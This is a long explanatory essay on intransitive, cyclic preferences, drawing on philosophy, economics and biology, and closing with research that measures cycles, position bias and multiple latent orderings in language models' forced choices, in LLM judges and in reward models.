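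The same pattern appears in judgements that have true answers, such as which of two cities is larger. One simple method goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, from the most reliable to the least, and stops at the first clue that favours one city. A more cautious method continues until one city is two clues ahead. Thorstad shows that the cautious method can rate A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. At least one of those judgements must be false, but the cautious method may still be right more often than the simple one because no single misleading clue can decide the answer. Thorstad gives reasons to expect this improvement but does not measure it.

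He also describes a shopper who compares two cereals carefully once, then keeps buying the winner, Mighty Muesli, until something prompts her to think again. Over the months, the boxes shrink and the price rises. When she reconsiders, she switches to Good Granola, although neither cereal has changed since the previous week, so her last two choices conflict. A shopper who applied one crude rule every week, such as always buying the better-quality cereal, would never contradict herself, but she would still be buying the muesli. The careful shopper's inconsistency is slight in that it appears only occasionally, and it results from a reasonable way of saving effort.

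This is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's result, which compares finished sets of credences, whereas Thorstad compares ways of producing them. Someone who already has incoherent credences can gain accuracy by moving towards coherence, yet may lose accuracy by switching to a method that always produces coherent ones. According to Jackson, Staffel herself thinks that people simplify their reasoning by treating near-certainties as true, and may become slightly incoherent as a result.

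Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of coherence in a difficult position. If they say people should be as coherent as possible whatever the consequences, they must explain why anyone should accept worse decisions for the sake of coherence. If they say coherence is a requirement of rationality but not always what people ought to pursue, they concede that someone can be irrational in their sense without deserving criticism. And if they weigh coherence against good decisions, they need to say how much each counts. An all-or-nothing theorist can take the second option fairly comfortably, because it separates whether a person has broken a requirement from whether she should have put more effort into meeting it.

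### Noise and hunger

The car buyer's rule is a shortcut for someone who could have weighed everything, but cycles may also help an agent who weighs everything unreliably. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) uses a computational model and three experiments to argue that intransitive choices can increase a person's earnings when random brain activity disturbs the decision. It attributes these choices to *selective integration*, a bias that gives less weight to whichever option is weaker at each point in the comparison.

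For example, suppose one option scores 6, 6 and 3 on three attributes, and another scores 5, 5 and 4. The totals are 15 and 14. If a random error, typically of about 2 points, affects the final comparison, a person will choose the worse option about 31 per cent of the time. Now suppose she halves the lower score on each attribute before adding. The totals become 13.5 and 9, and with the same error she chooses the worse option only about 1 per cent of the time.

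Halving the lower scores can also mislead her. If the first option scored 1 instead of 3 on the last attribute, it would be worse overall, with 13 points to 14. She would still favour it by 12.5 to 9. The method can also produce cycles:

| | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each option has a total of 6, but when she compares them in pairs she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 5.5 to 4.5. The three options are equally good, so this cycle doesn't lead her to a worse one. An exploiter could still charge her to trade around the cycle.

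Whether the method helps depends on how large the error is and which options she usually meets. Without error, no method does better than adding up the full scores. In simulations described by the University of Oxford, selective integration produced more intransitive choices but higher earnings when the decision process was noisy. Participants whose decisions were more affected by late-stage noise also relied more on selective integration. So "optimal" in the paper's title means best for someone who cannot eliminate the noise.

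In a related argument, the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that natural selection can favour animals whose choices among food sources are intransitive, because the best choice depends on an animal's energy reserves and on what it can expect to find later. Suppose, for example, that a bird can eat three berries in the open, two at the edge of a hedge, or one inside it, and that it chooses the most food when hungry and the safest place when full. If it is hungry when it chooses between three berries and two, and between two and one, but full when it chooses between one and three, it will take three over two, two over one, and one over three.

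A defender of transitivity can reply that the bird's full policy, to eat as much as possible when hungry and stay safe when full, is consistent. This policy may give the bird a better chance of surviving than any other. Chances of survival are numbers, so they rank policies transitively. The cycle appears only in a record that leaves out the bird's hunger, just as the commuter's cycle may disappear once the record includes the weather.

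The reply works less well for the noisy chooser. Her method may also be the best available, and expected earnings rank methods transitively. But her comparisons of A, B and C form a cycle even if her condition and the options stay the same. A defender of transitivity can say either that a rational method has given her irrational preferences, or that she is indifferent among three equally good options and her choices are a poor guide to what she prefers.

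## Attributing preferences to an agent whose choices cycle

A defender of transitivity who says that the noisy chooser is really indifferent can make a similar reply about almost any agent whose choices cycle. The agent may have made a mistake, changed her mind between choices, or seen the options differently from how the observer described them. Nobody has cyclic preferences if such replies always succeed, but if one fails, the observer still has to decide what that agent prefers.

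### Preference and length

Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, who with J. C. C. McKinsey described Mr. S. in 1955, later disagreed about transitivity. Davidson thought that attitudes must be largely transitive to count as preferences at all, while Suppes thought that experiments should settle whether preferences are transitive.

In *Mental Events*, Davidson explains his view by comparison with length. We can rank lengths, or assign numbers to them, only if "longer than" is transitive. Measuring also requires a test, such as laying two rods side by side to see which sticks out. If transitivity holds and the test is sound, no three rods can form a cycle in which each tests longer than the next. Davidson considers three things that someone who seems to have found such rods might say, and each has a counterpart for choices.

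| Three rods, each longer than the next | Three choices that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| "Longer than" is not transitive | Preference is not transitive |
| The test does not measure length | The choices do not show what the agent prefers |
| The rods are not rigid | The agent or the options changed between choices |

If we gave up transitivity, the concept of length would have nothing to apply to, and if we gave up the test, it would be unclear what anyone had meant by "longer". Davidson thinks we need not choose between these answers, because the laws and the tests support one another and together partly define what a rigid physical object is. He thinks the same holds for the mind. We can attribute a desire to someone only as part of a workable theory of what she believes, wants and intends, and such a theory can work only if it represents her as largely consistent. Elsewhere he grants that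 preference is a less extreme case than weight, but he still finds it unclear what should convince us that a man had cyclic preferences at a single time.

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines arguing with a tenant who can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. The tenant prefers large to medium and medium to small because the larger house is only $200 more, but he prefers small to large because $400 is a lot more. When Davidson objects that decision theory forbids this, the tenant replies that those are Davidson's standards, not his. Davidson asks which house he would choose if all three were available. The tenant says he would take the large one, because he prefers small to large only when the medium house is unavailable. Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining why this is irrational.

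Davidson concludes that he should never have asked the tenant to accept the principles of decision theory, because the tenant already follows them most of the time, as anyone with preferences must. When the tenant violates them, he violates his own standards. Davidson holds that irrationality is always a conflict among a person's attitudes, never a fault in a single one. A cycle fits this description well, since none of the tenant's three preferences is odd by itself.

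Davidson's argument allows cyclic preferences but limits how many an observer can make sense of. He sets no exact limit. He denies there is a definite list of basic principles, and he thinks how much deviation we can understand depends on the case. A small lapse is easy to understand when the rest of a person's attitudes make sense. As the lapses grow, it becomes less clear what any of those attitudes are. The film-goer's 44 orderly answers make it reasonable to say that she prefers her fifth film to her third. If someone answered all 45 questions by tossing a coin, saying that he "prefers" the fifth film would mean only that he once picked it.

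Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, complains that Davidson proves nothing in detail. Suppes can hardly think of a question that has been studied more thoroughly than the transitivity of preference and indifference. He also denies that decision theory can be tested only by interpreting speech, and he rejects the claim that only creatures with language have beliefs. When we say that a dog waiting at the door expects its owner to come home, he sees no good reason not to take this literally. If he is right, we can ask whether gray jays have cyclic preferences even though they cannot talk.

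The two views conflict less than they seem to. The experiment with the jays could reveal an intransitive pattern only because so much else about the birds was orderly, such as their wanting raisins and disliking going far into a tube. If they had entered the tubes without regard to the raisins, a biologist would have concluded that the test did not measure their preferences. Suppes is right that evidence can show a particular cycle, but it can do so only against the kind of background Davidson describes.

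### Describing the options

Davidson also warns of the opposite danger, that an observer who explains irrationality too well turns it into a hidden form of rationality. The easiest way to do this is to redescribe the options.

John Broome's Maurice has a cycle among Rome, climbing and staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have climbed. We can split "staying at home" into two outcomes, according to which trip he turned down. All his choices then fit one ranking:

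1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. climbing
4. home, having turned down the mountains

The same method would remove any cycle. One could say that the coffee drinker wants "one lump when the other cup has two", "two lumps when the other has three" and "three lumps when the other has one". If every outcome includes the menu it came from, choices from different menus never concern the same outcomes, so they cannot conflict. Gustafsson points out that the ban on cycles would then permit any series of choices.

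Broome's remedy, the *principle of individuation by justifiers*, treats two outcomes as different if and only if a rational person may prefer one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice, his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes and he has no cycle. The coffee drinker has no such reason to care whether the cup she left on the counter held two lumps or three. The cup she took is the same outcome either way, so her cycle remains.

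Gustafsson objects that Broome's principle goes wrong if rationality ever requires a preferential gap. Suppose two careers are so unlike that a rational person must neither prefer either one nor be indifferent between them. Since no preference is permitted, the principle treats the careers as the same outcome, which is absurd. Gustafsson proposes instead that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A gap is not indifference, so the careers remain distinct. The two principles agree whenever indifference is the only rational alternative to having a preference.

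The coffee drinker arguably ought to be indifferent between cups that taste the same to her. If so, Gustafsson's own principle implies that one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three. But one lump and three taste different, so they cannot be the same outcome. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one tastes different from three while two tastes the same as three. The cups with one and two lumps are therefore distinct outcomes, and she need not be indifferent between them.

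Both principles presuppose a view about what it is rational to care about. If only one of two observers thinks cowardice matters, they might agree about every choice Maurice makes but disagree about whether his preferences are cyclic, and formal rules cannot settle that disagreement.

Redescription also commits Maurice to a preference he can never act on. He must prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down the mountains. Nobody can offer him that choice, because the two outcomes differ only in which trip was available.

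His hopes could still provide evidence. Suppose only one trip is running this week and he is waiting to hear which. If it is the trip to Rome, he will stay at home, and if it is the climbing trip, he will climb. Under the ranking of four outcomes, he prefers staying at home without cowardice to climbing, so he should hope for the trip to Rome. If his preferences really are cyclic, he prefers climbing to staying at home, so he should hope for the climbing trip.

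### One ranking from inconsistent choices

Some agents' choices still form a cycle after an observer has decided how to describe the options. Economists often need a ranking anyway, because they want to know which options would make the agent better off. Slater's method finds the ranking that reverses the fewest of the agent's choices between two options. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a measure that works for menus of any size.

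They start with a possible ranking and look at each choice the person made. If she chose the best option on the menu according to that ranking, the choice costs nothing. Otherwise, it costs one *swap* for every option on the menu that ranks above the one she took. The *swaps index* is the average cost per choice under the ranking that makes this average lowest, and that ranking is her *swaps preference*. In symbols, the index is the minimum, over all rankings P, of

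Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of all her choices in which she faced menu A and took a. When every menu is a pair, the index is simply the smallest share of choices that she would have to reverse.

With larger menus, the index also reflects how bad a choice was. Suppose a viewer chooses among three films 100 times, with her choices spread fairly evenly over the possible menus, and 99 of them fit one ranking. The remaining choice is from all three films. If she takes her second favourite, the index is 0.01, and if she takes the worst, it is 0.02. The Houtman–Maks index is the same in both cases, because it counts only how many choices must be left out for the rest to fit one ranking.

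Counting contradictions can even make the milder of two mistakes look worse. Suppose 70 per cent of her orderly choices are between the best film and the second best, with 10 per cent from each of the other three menus. Taking the worst film from the full menu then contradicts only 30 per cent of her orderly choices, while taking the second best, the milder mistake, contradicts 80 per cent.

Apesteguia and Ballester interpret the index as a loss of welfare. This interpretation gives each place in the ranking equal weight, although the gap between first and second may matter much more to the agent than the gap between second and third. They also show that the swaps preference recovers the agent's true ranking under many models in which she has one but sometimes makes mistakes.

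Almost every set of data provably has only one swaps preference, but a few choices can change the result. Suppose someone chooses x over y 34 times, y over z 34 times and z over x 32 times, and never makes the opposite choices. Her swaps preference is x, y, z, because this ranking overrules only 32 of her choices and every other ranking overrules at least 34. If she chose z over x three more times, x, y, z would overrule 35 choices, and the rankings y, z, x and z, x, y would tie at 34.

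One of their examples shows how much the preferences we attribute to an agent depend on the method we choose. The example, with numbers and dishes added here, describes a woman's lunches at a canteen over 100 days.

| On the menu | Days | She always takes |
|---|---|---|
| soup, salad | 45 | soup |
| salad, pasta | 45 | salad |
| soup, salad, pasta | 5 | salad |
| soup, pasta | 5 | pasta |

Her choices from pairs form a cycle. The ranking soup, salad, pasta requires ten swaps, five for the days when she took salad from the full menu and five for the days when she took pasta over soup. Any other ranking puts salad above soup or pasta above salad, and so contradicts at least 45 choices. Her swaps preference is therefore soup, salad, pasta, and the index is 0.1.

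But she always took pasta when the only choices were soup and pasta. The method overrules those choices because the canteen rarely offered that menu. Suppose the canteen had offered soup and pasta on 45 days and soup and salad on five, and she had taken the same dish from each menu as before. Her swaps preference would then be salad, pasta, soup, with soup moving from first place to last even though her habits hadn't changed.

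### Keeping only the settled comparisons

Another approach is to attribute fewer preferences and give up on a complete ranking. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman independently reached the same relation by treating a person as a group of conflicting selves.

The canteen customer never takes soup when pasta is available, or pasta when salad is available. The Bernheim–Rangel relation therefore ranks pasta above soup and salad above pasta. It does not rank soup against salad, since she has taken each when she could have had the other. The relation is not transitive, because transitivity would require salad to rank above soup. But Bernheim and Rangel proved that it never contains a cycle if the data cover every menu, so at least one option always has nothing ranked above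 it, in this case salad.

Hiroki Nishimura's *transitive core* compares how two options fare against all the others. It ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

- if y is at least as good as z, then so is x
- if z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y

In the lunch example, one dish counts as at least as good as another if she ever took it when the other was available. Soup and salad tie, salad beats pasta, and pasta beats soup. Salad does at least as well as soup in every comparison and better against pasta, so the core ranks salad above soup. It leaves the other two pairs unranked. For instance, salad beats pasta directly, but soup ties with salad and loses to pasta, which violates the second condition.

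| Pair | Swaps preference | Bernheim–Rangel | Transitive core |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup and salad | soup | unranked | salad |
| salad and pasta | salad | salad | unranked |
| soup and pasta | soup | pasta | unranked |

The three methods never all agree on a pair, and on two of the pairs they give opposite rankings. The swaps preference uses the whole record, including how often she made each choice. The other two methods ignore frequencies, so they would give the same results however often the canteen offered each menu.

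The Bernheim–Rangel relation ignores how often each option is chosen, so it is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose someone truly prefers x to y but chooses y by mistake one time in ten. She has a 12 per cent chance of making 20 choices without a mistake, and a single mistake leaves the pair unranked. An observer who collects more choices will therefore tend to attribute fewer preferences to her.

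The transitive core is more useful when cycles involve only a few of the options. If the only options are three that form a cycle, it ranks none of them. For the agent who would pay $20 to avoid D, it ranks A, B and C above D but doesn't rank those three against each other. For the film-goer, it keeps 42 of her 45 comparisons and drops only the three among her third, fourth and fifth films. For her friend, who prefers his tenth film to his first, it keeps only 28. For the coffee drinker with a row of cups holding one to twenty lumps, it ranks the sweeter of two cups higher when they are at least three lumps apart and leaves closer pairs unranked, much as a threshold model would.

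Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe an agent with two relations. The first contains the comparisons she finds easy and is sure about. It must be transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The second contains her choice from every pair of options and may cycle. For example, most people would easily choose a sure $10 over a sure $5 but could struggle to choose between two complicated gambles.

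Two conditions connect the relations. First, her choices must respect every comparison she is sure about. Second, if she chooses x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, she must also choose x over z. The same applies if she is sure that x is at least as good as y and chooses y over z. The agent with four options meets these conditions if she is sure that D is the worst and never chooses it, even though her choices among A, B and C cycle.

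An observer can see her choices but not how sure she is of each comparison. At most, she is sure of the comparisons in the transitive core of her choices, and she may not be sure of all of them. Being sure of any comparison outside the core would break the second condition.

Nishimura and Ok prove that any such pair of relations corresponds to a set of transitive orderings, some of which may be incomplete. The agent is sure of a comparison when all the orderings support it, and may make a choice when at least one does. Three orderings are enough for the agent with four options. All three put D last, but one ranks A above B, another B above C, and the third C above A. None of them can rank A, B and C completely. The ranking A, B, C, for example, would put A above C, but she never chooses A over C.

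Davidson reached a similar view by a different argument. He argued that we can explain some irrationality only by supposing that a mind has overlapping parts, each more consistent than the whole. He did not think of these parts as separate agents, and the incomplete orderings support his caution, because none of the three could determine her choices by itself.

Attributing both relations also has a drawback when she has to choose from a menu. Nishimura and Ok first remove any option she is sure is worse than another on the menu. They then take the smallest group of remaining options whose members all beat everything outside it, and allow her to choose any member of that group. Suppose the film-goer's friend is sure of every comparison in the core. The rule allows him to choose his first, second or tenth film when all ten are on the menu. If he gave up his one odd preference, the tenth film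 would come last, and an adviser would probably do better to assume that this preference was a mistake.

### What choices alone cannot settle

All these methods add an assumption about which choices to trust. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that such assumptions are needed however much of the agent's behaviour we observe.

An explanation of behaviour can be divided into what the agent wants and how it turns those wants into choices. An observer sees only the choices, and any set of wants could produce exactly those choices if combined with some way of choosing. At least five explanations fit a coffee drinker who takes one lump of sugar over two, two over three, and three over one.

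| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| sweeter coffee | picks the worse cup when two taste the same |
| less sugar | picks the worse cup when she can taste that it is sweeter |
| exactly the cup she takes from each pair | never makes a mistake |
| exactly the cup she leaves in each pair | always picks the worse one |
| nothing | follows a fixed habit |

Watching her longer would not help, because each explanation can account for every choice she might make. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help either. The last three explanations need little more than a description of her behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation of it can be. A realistic account has to describe both her wants and her weaknesses, and will probably be more complicated. We cannot even use simplicity to distinguish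 someone who pursues a goal from someone who wants the opposite and always fails, because reversing both the wants and the way they lead to choices adds almost nothing to an explanation's length.

Explaining her choices as free of mistakes is another form of unrestricted redescription, because it makes her perfectly rational by attributing to her whatever wants fit her choices. Broome's and Gustafsson's principles exclude this explanation, but only by adding a judgement about what it is rational to want.

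Counting mistakes does not settle which preference she has. If she wants sweeter coffee, two of her three choices are mistakes, and if she wants less sugar, only one is. The rule of fewest reversals would therefore favour "less sugar". But if she cannot taste a difference of one lump, two mistakes between neighbouring cups are what we should expect.

Davidson saw the same difficulty in interpreting people, which he thought involved "too many unknowns for the number of equations". His solution is to assume at first that the other person is much like us, and to give up parts of that assumption as evidence builds up. This gives us grounds to reject the idea that the drinker wants whichever cup she turns down, but not to decide whether she mainly wants sweetness or less sugar, since plenty of people want each.

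### Evidence beyond the choices

Other evidence, such as response times, can narrow the possibilities, but only if the observer makes an assumption about how to interpret it. If the drinker hesitates between one lump and two but immediately takes three over one, she may be sure only of the second comparison. This assumes that people decide quickly when they are sure. Impulsive choices can also be quick, so an observer who thinks she is trying to cut down on sugar could interpret her speed as a sign of temptation.

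The reasons she gives may be more informative. If she explains that she takes less sugar whenever she cannot taste the difference, we have little basis for calling those choices slips. But people do not always follow the principles they endorse. In the experiment on stochastic dominance, most of those who said they wanted to follow the principle broke it at least once. Reasons are most convincing when they also predict something new. For example, Maurice's concern about cowardice predicts which trip he hopes is running.

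An observer can also show her all three choices together and ask whether she wants to change any of them. Different answers would support attributing different preferences to her.

| Her response | What to attribute |
|---|---|
| She withdraws one choice as a mistake | one ordering, with an occasional slip |
| She cannot say which of two similar cups she would rather have | a partial ordering, with gaps between similar cups |
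| She ranks the cups one way for taste and another for health, and has no overall view | several orderings |
| She understands the cycle and stands by every preference | cyclic preferences, with no ordering of these three cups |

These attributions have different consequences. If she has one ordering, a friend can help her by pointing out the slip. If her preferences have a gap between similar cups, they don't commit her to paying to exchange one for another. The exploiter's original argument applies directly only if she stands by the cycle. An agent may also have different orderings at different times, like the adviser whose preferred meeting place depended on where she was teaching that day. Combining the adviser's choices into one ranking would misdescribe her on most days.

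We can attribute preferences to someone without attributing an ordering. Someone who stands by a cycle still has a definite preference between any two cups. But if a person's answers change whenever we ask, with no pattern and no reasons, they may have no preferences among the cups.

Inviting people to revise their choices can change their preferences. In an experiment with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson offered people the same pairs of options over a series of sessions, without feedback. The options were too complex for people to remember their earlier answers. Their cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. When Davidson took the option a person chose more often across all the sessions to be the one they preferred, almost no inconsistencies remained. He took this as a sign that people had consistent values from the start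 and became better at choosing by them. But making choices alters later ones, as he also recognised, so the repeated sessions may have created some of the consistency.

The further a cycle reaches, the more depends on the extra evidence. For the film-goer, the transitive core and all three of her nearest rankings agree on 42 of the 45 comparisons. Only the three among her third, fourth and fifth films remain in dispute, and she could probably resolve them by explaining how much she minds a long film. A gray jay cannot explain or withdraw a choice, so a biologist has to rely on what it does, how quickly it does it, and what such a bird could plausibly want.

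## Cycles in the choices of language models

Unlike a gray jay, a language model can explain its choices. It is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict repeatedly which piece of text comes next. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times without it getting hungry, tired or practised in between. Whether its answers express preferences is a separate question. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and takes no position on whether a model experiences anything. This limited definition is enough to ask whether a model's choices form cycles.

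### Repeated forced choices

The usual experiment offers two options, labelled A and B, and asks the model to answer with one label. The model gives each label a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Repeating the question gives a choice frequency, as in experiments on people, except that each new conversation starts without memory of the last.

Within a single question, the labels have scores, and the odds of choosing one over the other depend only on the difference between their scores, as in a noisy utility model. But an option's score can change when its rival changes, so a cycle is possible. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, therefore define tests that compare answers across questions. One checks whether a model's third choice confirms the ranking that its first two imply. Another checks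 whether the odds between two options stay the same when a third option, worse than both, is added.

The order of the options, the wording of the question and the labels can all change a model's answer, even when the options stay the same. Order can distort the results most. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first, and the experimenter shows it each pair once, with the two options in random order. Its choices will then look random, and on average one triple in four will form a cycle, although the content of the options plays no part in its choices.

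Some real models come close to this. Wang and colleagues offered 20 models pairs of work tasks and estimated how much the order of the tasks affected their choices. When a model otherwise ranked two tasks equally, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first by odds of about 257 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1, and GPT 5.4 favoured the second by only about 1.6 to 1.

Researchers can show every pair in both orders and average the results, but they must then interpret the average. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that when GPT-4o had no firm choice between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because counting such cases as 50–50 made their fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But the same answers could come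 from a preferential gap. Repeating the question with a small sum of money added to one outcome would help to distinguish indifference from a gap.

### One noisy utility function

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 500 outcomes. These ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, normally ten times for each version of the question, and concentrated on the pairs that would be most informative about the ranking.

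They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and chose the values that best fitted the answers. In their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. The option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. The averages therefore form a ranking, and any cycle in the answers has to count as noise.

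More capable models chose more decisively, and a single utility function fitted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent when coin tosses decide each choice. The film-goer with one misplaced answer among 45 has a similar rate, 0.8 per cent. With 500 outcomes, though, even a 1 per cent rate would mean about 200,000 cycles.

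The choice of outcomes also helps to keep the rate of cycles low. Many of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in value, and almost any chooser would rank a kayak above an asteroid strike. Consistency on such a list is weak evidence of consistency in close comparisons, as it was for the agent who would pay $20 to avoid her least favourite option.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities therefore predict some choices outside the A-or-B format, but they fail to predict many others.

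Unlike the models in that study, those tested by Wang and colleagues had to start whichever task they picked. The 20 models included much newer ones, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model picked one of two Quora-style questions and answered it. In another, it picked one of two pieces of professional work and began it. The comparisons covered 2,400 triples of questions and 1,680 triples of work tasks.

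On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Removing the six models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. On the work tasks, the correlation among the 13 models left after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the apparent trend may therefore come from weak models responding to position rather than from how they rank the tasks.

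Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them. This view is reasonable for anyone worried about exploitation, since an exploiter who writes the offers can always list the trade he wants first, and a model that always takes the first option will accept it. But such a model need not have cyclic preferences among the tasks, and reversing one of its choices would be the wrong fix.

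### Several orderings in one model

Noise around one ranking is not the only explanation for cyclic answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model may switch between several rankings, like the adviser who picked the meeting place nearest to that day's teaching. They studied seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four tasks with 50 items each:

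- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ordering with random noise could explain the answers. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, choice frequencies must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. They measured how far the frequencies fell short of that condition on average and compared this with the shortfall expected by chance. They rejected the single ordering in nearly all cases.

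The result held when both the wording and the order were fixed, so averaging over different versions of the question does not explain it. The typical shortfall exceeded what chance would produce by only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but by about nine points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is too broad. Economists also use that name for a random draw from several rankings, and the adviser's choices break even the weak condition. Independent noise around one ordering can break the strong condition too, if it is larger for some options than for others. Here is an example in the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted:

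| Option | Average utility | Spread of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 3 |
| y | 1 | 0.5 |
| z | 0 | 0.5 |

This chooser takes x over y 63 per cent of the time, y over z 92 per cent, and x over z 74 per cent. This violates the strong condition, which requires the last figure to be at least 92 per cent. Yet the majority choices contain no cycle and follow the ranking given by the average utilities.

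So the test counts against a single ordering only if the noise is assumed to be equal. Majority cycles are harder to reconcile with a single ordering, whether the noise is equal or not. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If those majorities are not due to chance, no ranking by average utility can produce them.

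In the alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose, the model draws one of up to five orderings each time it answers. The probability of choosing i over j is then

P(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Here πₖ is the share of answers that use ordering k, and αₖ is the share of those answers that amount to a coin toss. The θs are the utilities in ordering k, and σ is now a function that turns a difference in utility into a probability.

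The effective number of orderings measures how many matter. It is n for n equally common orderings and lower when some are rare. Many people's answers to the car dilemmas split into three orderings with shares of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which gives an effective number of 2.57. The most common ordering spares children and pregnant women, while the second spares doctors and executives over them.

On the same dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of orderings of 1.00, and its one ordering resembled the most common human one. DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.89, close to the limit of five. In simulations, the method became less reliable when there really were five orderings.

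Extra orderings make any model more flexible, so Chawla and colleagues also tested the models' predictions. They hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted each model to the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been hidden. The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. But the single-ordering models they tested all had equal noise. A version with unequal noise, like the one Mazeika and colleagues used, would be a stronger comparison.

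The results for Gemma 4 31B are a further reason to try one. Chawla and colleagues found a single ordering for it on three of the four tasks, but on all three its answers violated the strong condition more than chance would allow, so switching between orderings cannot explain those violations. They also acknowledge that the noise in different comparisons may be correlated, which their method cannot distinguish from a mixture.

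The triangle inequality provides a stricter test of the mixture. Each part of the mixture, including the coin tosses, gives the same choice frequencies as drawing a ranking at random, so the whole mixture must satisfy the inequality. Frequencies that clearly violated it would be evidence against the mixture and for real cycles.

Birnbaum objected to such tests on people because a person's answers are not independent of one another. A language model's answers are independent by design when it answers each question in a new conversation. But separate conversations also leave no single round of answers in which researchers could observe one ordering or one cycle. To learn whether a model would keep its cyclic choices, researchers would have to present all three comparisons in one conversation and ask whether it would change any of its answers.

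### Judging and preferring

None of these four tasks has a model choose which outcome it would prefer, and two of them have correct answers. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Almost 14 per cent of the triples that included Denver violated the strong condition, compared with under 6 per cent overall. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion. Unlike a cycle among preferred outcomes, a cycle about population always involves at least one factual mistake.

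The distinction also applies to models that evaluate other models' work. Developers often show a language model two answers to a question and ask it which is better. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three such judges on long answers to questions that call for an explanation. They asked for each verdict three times, at the least random setting, and took the majority.

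| Judge | Cycles | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer judges. Jahan and colleagues do not state how many triples they tested. They treat a triple as untestable when one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because no cycle is then possible. If they left those triples out of the total, a judge that chose at random would have a cycle rate of at least one in three, rather than one in four.

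GPT-4o produced fewer than a third as many cycles as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but agreed with people only about one percentage point more often. A model judging answers can apply the wrong standard consistently, such as always favouring the longer answer. Its cycle rate is useful to someone who wants a stable ranking, but is a poor measure of whether the ranking is right. It is also weak evidence of what the same model would choose for itself. The task experiments of Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring this, because the model has to act on its choice.

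### Reward models that allow cycles

Cycles also matter for how developers train language models. Developers often collect human comparisons of pairs of responses and train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict them. The standard reward model gives each response a single score and treats the higher-scoring response in a pair as the one people are more likely to prefer, so it cannot represent a cycle even if people's choices contain one.

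Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second part to the score. In a simplified form, response i's advantage over response j is

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The first part is the difference between the two responses' ordinary rewards. In the second part, each response has a list of numbers v, and the matrix W combines the two lists into a number whose sign reverses when the responses are swapped. This second, cyclic part must average zero over all of a response's rivals, as in HodgeRank, so that it gives no response an overall advantage.

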